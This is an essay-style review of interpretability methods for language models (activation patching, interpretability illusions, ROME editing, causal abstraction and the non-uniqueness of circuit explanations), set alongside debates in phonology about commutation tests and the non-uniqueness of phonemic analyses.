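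An ordinary commutation test avoids this mistake because a speaker who says "beat" instead of "bead" changes both cues, the vowel and the final consonant, at once. The analyst does not need to know which cues there are, but may then credit the whole difference to the consonant. A researcher who patches a network, by contrast, must decide which components to replace together.

Even here the likeness is incomplete. Removing the voicing from a recording leaves the vowel length unchanged, and the listener relies on that remaining cue. But several of the backup heads in GPT-2 small change their output when the name movers are removed. They are more like a speaker who notices that the voicing has failed and lengthens the vowel.

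In a near-merger, speakers pronounce two groups of words differently but report that they sound the same. A teenager from Albuquerque, for example, pronounced "fool" and "full" differently without knowing it. Labov and two colleagues first described such cases in 1972. Nearly twenty years later, Labov and colleagues wrote that these cases had proved hard to reconcile with the standard idea of the phoneme. Bowie, in *Dialect Contact and Dialect Change*, calls the finding counterintuitive but lists several later studies that confirm it.

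Exchanging the two vowels in a near-merger changes nothing for these listeners because they do not use the difference to identify words. No other cue is making up for the exchange, so replacing other sounds along with the vowel would not reveal a hidden role for it in recognition, whereas a joint knockout does reveal one for a backup head.

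## When replacing a part changes the output without revealing the mechanism

A patch can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally use the patched part to produce that answer. The patch may put the network into a state that no input produces, or it may open a route to the output that the network does not normally use. A patch may also disturb a part that the network needs for many tasks, in which case the researcher learns little about the task under study.

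### States that no input produces

Suppose two components each output 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. To test the first component on a singular sentence, a researcher must replace its output with another value. Zero is far from both of its normal outputs. The average, 5, is closer, but the component never outputs it. A real activation from a plural sentence, 6, is a normal output, but the second component still outputs 4, so later layers receive a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run.

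Using real activations reduces the problem but does not remove it, much as a consonant cut from a real recording can still sound wrong before another vowel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this geometrically. Suppose the ordinary activations for one type of input fill a circle. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one activation with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point about 41 per cent further from the centre than the edge of the circle. With enough exchanges, some patched activations will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

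Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods: adding an average difference between activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and swapping a subspace found by a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that differed measurably from ordinary ones.

Some of these differences are harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, for example, replacing 3 with 1 makes no difference to them, even if 1 never occurs in that context. To show how a difference can mislead, Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has an activation of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which feed three units:

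unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, *b* − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Unit 3 is 0 for all four.

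A researcher could try to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This works for both B activations. But the first becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. The patch therefore produces the expected answer through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to recognize A.

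The same equations give the scores for other replacements.

| Change to the B activation | Score from (0, 0, 1, 0) | Score from (0, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with the average A activation | 0 | 0 |
| Replace it with the A activation (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Copy only the first number of that A activation | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Add the difference between the averages | 0.5 | 0.25 |

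The network classifies the average of two A activations as B, so patching in an average can fail even when each of the averaged activations would have worked. Copying the first number produces an ordinary A activation in one case and (1, 0, 1, 1) in the other. No input produces (1, 0, 1, 1), and it scores higher than any real A input.

An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a number supplied by the context. After the patch that activates unit 3, the network answers A if this number is below 0.75 and C if it is higher. In ordinary runs it never answers C while the number is below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss this effect.

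Grant and colleagues modified distributed alignment search to keep patched activations closer to ordinary ones. They added a penalty for the distance between a patched activation and the average of real activations that should have the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made patched activations more like ordinary ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task, searches that kept patched activations closer to ordinary ones also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on. But Grant and colleagues warn that a small distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids activating a route the model normally doesn't use.

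### A route that is normally unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching a single direction can open such a route. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

hidden activation = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third number carries the input to the output.

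Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is (1, 1, 0), divided by √2 to give it length 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first number differs. But the patch has to change the first and second numbers equally, so it raises each by 2. The change in the first number doesn't affect the output, but the change in the second is doubled, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judging by the output alone, the researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, although the third number still carries the old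 value.

A transformer's MLPs can have many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768. The 3,072 numbers can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested an MLP between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it, that when patched would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that does not. For the residual stream, they put a part in the second group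 if the three name movers do not use it to compute their queries.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Prompts where the model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: used part of the direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: ignored part | 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
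| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: used part of the direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of 100 per cent means that the two names are equally likely on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, as expected from the small network. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

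Makelov and colleagues' successful case is the direction in the residual stream. It kept most of its effect without the ignored part, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Its cosine similarity to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier components have written at a token position passes through it, whereas information can easily bypass an MLP.

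Makelov, Lange and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The conference version of their paper (2024) describes a test on 40 pairs of facts. Patching a learned direction in an MLP often changed the answer, but the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction.

### Whether this is an illusion

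Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term and see the results as discoveries about how networks represent information. Geiger helped develop distributed alignment search and is a co-author of the conference version of the Makelov paper.

One of their objections is that the test that removes the ignored part can reject a correct explanation. In the small network, the third number does carry the input, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). But the output ignores part of that direction, because a rise in the third number can cancel a fall in the second. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched with that vector, the output was 1.8, not 5.

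This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that restoring it to length 1 would make the discrepancy larger, but doing so makes it smaller. The hidden activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. So the objection holds for this network because neither version of the test separates the correct direction from the misleading one, which is not quite the reason Wu and colleagues give.

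Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP result too weak to need explaining. The patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2 per cent of the time, whereas they had often obtained much higher rates, including about 85 per cent in a study of another model. They add that reporting the fall in the logit difference as a percentage can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same.

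The change in GPT-2 small was not trivial in that sense. A 46.7 per cent fall in the logit difference would typically reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so it may not work for any other fact. The conference version acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting does not explain the result for names, because the test prompts in that experiment used different names, objects, places and sentence templates from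 the training prompts.

The two groups largely agree about what happens in the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names and got almost the same rates, 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They also expect directions of the disputed kind to be common in MLPs.

Researchers still disagree about whether such a direction belongs in an explanation of the network. The MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel, in which case the patch would have separated them. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the same reasoning would give a role to nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components. The result with random weights supports their view. It is reasonable to say that changing this direction can alter the model's preference, but there is little evidence that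 the model uses the MLP to keep track of the names.

### Parts that many behaviours need

A part can also be active in every ordinary run and necessary for the behaviour under study without being specific to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results of standard neuroscience methods against that knowledge.

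"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment on a simulation of a chip's 3,510 transistors, with three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated as the chip's behaviours. The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Some of these were necessary for just one game, so a researcher who did not know the chip might have wrongly concluded that they were specific to that game.

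No transistor in the chip is specific to one game. The chip reads a game's instructions from memory and carries them out with general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add or store numbers. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that adds two particular numbers while it starts. A transistor needed only for that sum would seem specific to *Donkey Kong*, but any other program that added the same numbers would need it too. Testing a fourth game, or running the same three for longer, would probably change the list of apparently specific transistors.

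Changing any of the 1,560 transistors stopped every game, so those transistors don't help explain any one game in particular. The circuits that Li and Subramani found in language models were also not specific to their tasks.

Removing a transistor is more like setting an activation to zero than like patching between two matched prompts. A matched patch preserves whatever the component does in the same way on both prompts, so it is less likely to pick out a part just because the whole network needs it. It can still do so, because a component that tracks names for many purposes will also respond when the names change. Jonas and Kording suggest simplifying the behaviour, for example by having the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. Even then, they regard locating a function as only a first step towards understanding it.

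### Finding a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, that layer should be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning and chose where to edit using causal tracing, which adds noise to a prompt and then restores activations. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small permanent change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer the researcher has chosen.

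Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and calculated:

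rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Both probabilities are for the false answer. If an edit raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

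Tracing added little to predictions of editing success, even when there was much more variation left to explain. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which may have left too few failures to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing itself.

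Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing indicates where the model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing tests where a change can override that information. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so an edit in one layer may outweigh the contributions of several others.

Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, in which an edit can create a new route through an MLP that did not store the fact. They approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL by changing the MLP's activation along one direction, and the two interventions matched closely in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. A successful ROME edit therefore does not prove that the layer had stored the fact, although creating a new route is not a fault in a method meant to change the model.

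Tracing's results depend on the researcher's settings, so it could also give the wrong location. Hase and colleagues tried different numbers of restored layers, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a method that sets activations to zero, but obtained similar results. They still consider tracing informative about where models carry facts, and note that ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing finds large effects, than at other tokens. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two models that are now old and small.

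### Checks that help to tell these errors apart

| Check | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare patched activations with ordinary ones | They lie outside the usual range, or activate neurons that are otherwise silent | An unnatural state |
| Remove the part of a direction that the next weights ignore | Most of the effect disappears | A normally unused route |
| Patch the whole component as well as the direction | The effect disappears or reverses | A normally unused route, or signals that usually cancel |
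| Disable the same part during unrelated tasks | Those tasks suffer about as much | A part with a general function |
| Make the same kind of change elsewhere | It works equally well in many places | An effect that does not show where the model stores the information |

None of these checks is conclusive by itself. For example, removing the ignored part cannot distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in Makelov and colleagues' small network. The same check is more convincing in GPT-2 small because patching the whole MLP and randomizing its weights lead to the same conclusion.

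Grant and colleagues also suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary ones. In their network, this turns (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer changes back to B. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural activation. But the new activation is also the average of the two real A activations, which the network misclassifies anyway. A safer check would use a real activation from an input of the intended class.

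A researcher who learns a direction from examples should use many pairs and test the direction on new ones, as Wu and colleagues recommend. The new pairs should also vary the surrounding text, because a patch that seems harmless in one context may change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

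## When several analyses fit the same substitutions

Two linguists can make the same sound substitutions, get the same answers from speakers and still arrive at different lists of phonemes. Chao (1934) argued in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* that neither need be wrong, because an analysis is good or bad for a particular purpose rather than simply correct or incorrect. One of his examples is syllables with "ts" and aspirated stops, which an analyst can divide into more or fewer units.

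The Mandarin consonants spelled "j", "q" and "x" in the standard romanization also fit several analyses. In the usual transcription, they occur only before high front vowels, such as the "ee" of "see", and the related glides. The consonants spelled "z", "c" and "s" never occur there, and neither do those spelled "g", "k" and "h". An analyst could therefore count "q" as a variant of "c", a variant of "k" or a separate phoneme. Substitution cannot decide among these analyses, because "q" never occurs in the same position as "c" or "k".

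Even this depends on the transcription. Take "qian" ("thousand"), "can" ("join") and "kan" ("publish"). If the "i" in "qian" is a glide between the consonant and the vowel, "qian" differs from the other two words by more than one sound. Duanmu instead treats the glide as part of how speakers pronounce "q", so the three words differ only in their first consonant, and the three consonants contrast. The pronunciation is the same under both analyses, so the result depends on how the analyst divided the words before exchanging sounds.

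Fu (1982), in *'Non-uniqueness' Dies Hard*, applied a measure of simplicity and a theory of features to the same Mandarin consonants. The two methods gave different results, and Fu concluded that Chao's problem was still unresolved.

### Hocus-pocus and God's truth

American linguists argued about this for years. Fischer-Jørgensen reports that Harris, like Chao, thought the analysis could vary with its purpose, and that he regarded phonemes as "purely logical symbols". McQuown objected in 1952 that this would make phonemics only an interesting game, and he wanted an analysis that agreed with speakers' intuitions.

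In the same year Householder named the two sides. "Hocus-pocus" linguists believe that only the data are given and that the linguist creates the structure. "God's truth" linguists believe that a language has a structure, which the linguist has to uncover.

Pike was on the side of God's truth. He admitted that linguists sometimes could not yet choose between two analyses, but he thought only one of them was correct. Hockett agreed, and proposed to judge an analysis by whether it predicts which new sentences are possible in the language. This test rules out mistaken analyses, but it does not settle whether "q" is a variant of "c" or of "k", because an analyst who states the rules accurately will predict the same Mandarin sentences either way.

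John Lotz took a position in between, using Twaddell's terms "microphoneme" and "macrophoneme". A microphoneme is a unit within one series of words, such as "pill, till, kill, bill", and a macrophoneme joins matching units from different series. Lotz once said that God created the microphonemes and linguists the macrophonemes. Fischer-Jørgensen also thinks the truth is between the extremes, since every description has to recognize certain contrasts but linguists have more freedom in some other decisions. The commutation test supports this division, since exchanging sounds can establish a contrast in one position but cannot show which sounds match across positions.

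### Choosing an analysis by shared criteria

Duanmu thinks Chao gave up too early. He argues that linguists can judge every analysis by the same criteria and so find the best one. His test case is the Chinese spoken in Chengdu, which has 326 syllables if tones are left out. He compares four ways of dividing them:

| Division | Parts of the word for "wear" | Phonemes | Criteria met, out of seven |
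|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant, glide and the rest of the syllable | tsʰ + u + an | 35 | 1 |
| Consonants and whole vowel combinations | tsʰ + ua + n | 42 | 0 |
| The smallest possible parts | t + s + h + u + a + n | 19 | 5 |
| Consonant with its glide, then two more positions | tsʰʷ + a + n | 46 | 7 |

The criteria include which syllables rhyme, why so many possible syllables do not exist, and whether the analysis agrees with phonetic measurements. For the first two divisions, Duanmu marks two of the seven results as unclear.

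Economy is also one of Duanmu's criteria, but the winning analysis has the most phonemes. Duanmu replies that an analysis with few phonemes may still need a long list of combinations. Dividing syllables into the smallest parts gives 12 single consonants and 27 consonant groups that can begin a syllable. The winning analysis counts all 39 as single consonants. Which analysis is more economical therefore depends on what the analyst counts.

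Measurements of duration favour the winning analysis more clearly. If the beginning of a syllable could contain several separate consonants, syllables with complicated beginnings should last longer. Hongmo Ren measured seven standard Mandarin syllables in 1983. Their average durations ranged only from 310 to 353 milliseconds, and the syllable with the simplest beginning was the third longest.

Response times support a different analysis. Karl Neergaard and Chu-Ren Huang asked people to repeat Mandarin syllables and measured how quickly they responded. The speed depends partly on how many similar words there are, and which words count as similar depends on how an analyst divides them. Of seven ways to divide the words, the one that best fitted the response times keeps vowel combinations whole and meets none of Duanmu's criteria. Duanmu objects that Neergaard and Huang ignored vowel length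 in 37 per cent of the syllables on their word list. This could have distorted their count of similar words, but he does not report a new calculation.

Duanmu shows that linguists can rule out some analyses using shared criteria. He doesn't quite refute Chao, who could reply that choosing the criteria is itself choosing a purpose. In the 2021 mailing-list discussion *papers on non-uniqueness in tone and stress*, one contributor recommends asking how competing analyses differ, as well as which is best.

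### Matching an algorithm to a network

Interpretability researchers meet a similar problem when they propose an algorithm for what a network does. Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The proposed algorithm is a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from others. The researcher maps each variable to its own part of the network, then makes the same exchange in both the algorithm and the network. If the hypothesis is right, the two give the same output after every exchange.

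Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm has a variable called "left", which is true if the first pair matches, and a variable called "right" for the second pair. A test of "left" could go like this:

1. Run both the algorithm and the network on A, A, B, C. "Left" is true and "right" is false, so the answer is "no".
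2. Run both on D, E, F, F. "Left" is false and "right" is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. In the algorithm, copy "left" from the second run into the first. Both variables are now false, so the answer becomes "yes".
4. In the network, copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores "left" from the second run into the first. The network should now answer "yes" too.

Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the network cannot pass this test by repeating the answer to one of them. The researcher repeats the procedure with many pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the algorithm's output. This is also the usual score for distributed alignment search. An accuracy of 100 per cent shows that the algorithm fits the network under that mapping, but another algorithm might fit just as well.

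### Counting the explanations in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such criteria lead to identification, meaning that the evidence leaves only one answer under stated assumptions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to search for explanations almost exhaustively.

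They first ran every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each interpretation defined which activations count as 0 and which as 1, and the gate's values had to match the neuron's behaviour throughout. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

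Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. XOR can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same output but have different intermediate values. They found 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each of the two algorithms.

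The totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits that differ by a single unnecessary connection count separately. But the two algorithms are different accounts of what the network calculates, and both pass the test.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other small networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number did not change significantly further beyond four gates.

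They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

Language models are much larger than these networks and have a different design. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to them, but think someone would have to show why it disappears. Their results don't settle the question, because larger networks had more explanations but networks with more tasks had fewer, and language models have far more neurons and far more tasks.

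### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The number of possible explanations also depends on how complicated the mapping may be. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if there is no limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that can do the task. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
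- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activation and compute the value of any variable, whether or not the network uses that variable. After an exchange, the mapping can select an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The mapping then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and respond to the activation it receives.

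Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if the activations are exact real numbers. Computers round numbers, so in practice the second assumption is an approximation.

They compared three kinds of these mappings to find out whether researchers could actually construct them. The simplest assigns each variable to particular neurons, and the next allows rotations, as distributed alignment search normally does. The most flexible uses a second neural network whose calculations the researcher can reverse.

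On the task with four items, rotations worked much less well in the last of three layers than in the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network stores "left" and "right" early on. With the flexible mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. Even on an untrained network, the flexible mapping reached more than 80 per cent.

The flexible mapping did not fit every algorithm, however. For one that stored a copy of the first item, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible mapping was too small in this case. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but a given search may not find it.

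They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. The flexible mapping scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. An untrained model has learned nothing about choosing names, so the score cannot show that it uses this algorithm. The proof covers only models that can do the task, so the problem also occurs in practice where the proof does not apply.

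Allowing only rotations prevents this, but assumes networks store information along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways, so the restriction could make a researcher reject a correct algorithm. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

Researchers had the same trouble with probes, small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorize the property instead of finding it in the network. Several researchers proposed ways to limit or penalize this, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved.

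### Whether there has to be one explanation

Some researchers do not mind having several explanations. If each lets them predict and control the network, they can use whichever suits the purpose, much as Chao recommended for phonemes. Méloux and colleagues discuss this position and note that Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search relies partly on it. They also give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic entities to describe the world but make identical predictions.

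The comparison with physics holds only if the explanations make the same predictions in every case. Two algorithms that fit a network on every substitution tried so far may still predict different outputs for a new kind of input or a larger intervention. Someone who wants to know how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation then has a practical reason to find out which algorithm is right.

### Ways to narrow the choice

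**New predictions.** Testing a mapping on new pairs is not enough if they resemble the training pairs. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy only on held-out pairs and still got perfect scores for untrained models. A stronger test uses the algorithm to predict what the network will do on ordinary prompts of a different kind. This test involves no mapping that could supply the answer. One example is the prediction that GPT-2 small would make mistakes when both names occurred twice.

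Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will leave only one. Several explanations in their experiments were equally simple, and they see little reason to reject a completely different account only because it has one more neuron. Simplicity also depends on what one counts, as with Duanmu's 19 and 46 phonemes. A researcher can simplify the algorithm by making the mapping more complicated, so the complexity of both should count.

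Replacing several units at once can distinguish explanations that agree about each replacement made alone, as with the lamp that needs any two of its three switches. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, requiring the explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. One way to test this is to replace everything outside the proposed circuit.

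**Evidence from training.** The largest Pythia model in the experiment began to learn the task with two names after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, so its score didn't show what the model had learned. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore a useful control. An improvement during training suggests that the model has learned something relevant to the variable, although a different algorithm might produce the same improvement.

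Several explanations may still fit the results of these tests. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the available evidence. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if the topic of a text changes whenever its sentiment does, a researcher cannot tell which of the two a component responds to. Testing texts that vary only one of them would reveal the difference.

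The researcher can still report what all the remaining explanations share. Lotz takes a similar position, that some contrasts belong to every acceptable description and the linguist chooses the rest.

### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network stays corrupted. An explanation is unique if no other explanation fits the evidence. These are separate claims, and a successful patch does not establish all three.

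Denoising tests whether a unit is sufficient for an output, but a sufficient unit may not be necessary. If either of two switches can light a lamp, for example, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Noising tests necessity more directly, although the replacement may disrupt something else and a backup may hide the loss.

A component that is both necessary and sufficient for an output can still have several explanations. For example, the whole XOR network is necessary and sufficient for its own output, but at least two algorithms fit it.

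Joshi and colleagues draw a similar limit around interventions. In their view, removing a circuit shows how that particular intervention affects behaviour on the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation" of the behaviour. They explain this with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests, using three levels of causal question that they take from Judea Pearl:

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
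|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A researcher can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse one particular request? | It would have done so in that run | The same change will work on other requests |

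Patching can answer the second question. It can also answer the third for any change researchers can make, because they can rerun the network on exactly the same request. But a collection of such answers does not show how the model will respond to other requests unless researchers add assumptions about what the requests have in common.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want researchers to write these assumptions down. Economists who claim that one thing causes another normally explain what must be true for their data to support the claim, and Lin and Liu propose a similar rule for interpretability. A paper should:

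1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each main assumption, or say what result would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption were false.

They list three assumptions for activation patching: the components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, the patch does not open a normally dormant route, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. For causal abstraction, they add two more: the match between algorithm and network must survive interventions, and the search must find a real match rather than a statistical accident.

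Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu found that in five papers, the researchers treated a good score, for example on faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two. In three others, the researchers did so partly. The remaining two papers were critiques of existing methods.

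Two people then classified 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. They judged that 19 of the papers used a score in place of an argument about identification. Under a more permissive rule, the count was 26.

The audit has serious limits. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them. For the 30 papers, the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. An abstract does not contain a section on assumptions, so the result of zero out of 30 is almost no evidence about the full papers. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the categories may have been unclear too.

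At least one of their classifications seems too harsh. They say that Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect object identification had no test that could have counted against its assumptions, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test.

The case for the rule does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu also answer three objections. To those who see interpretability as engineering, they reply that the rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. To those who find the rule premature, they reply that researchers may use any causal framework they like. The third objection is that authors would copy standard paragraphs without thinking, and Lin and Liu rely on reviewers to tell a real test from a formality.
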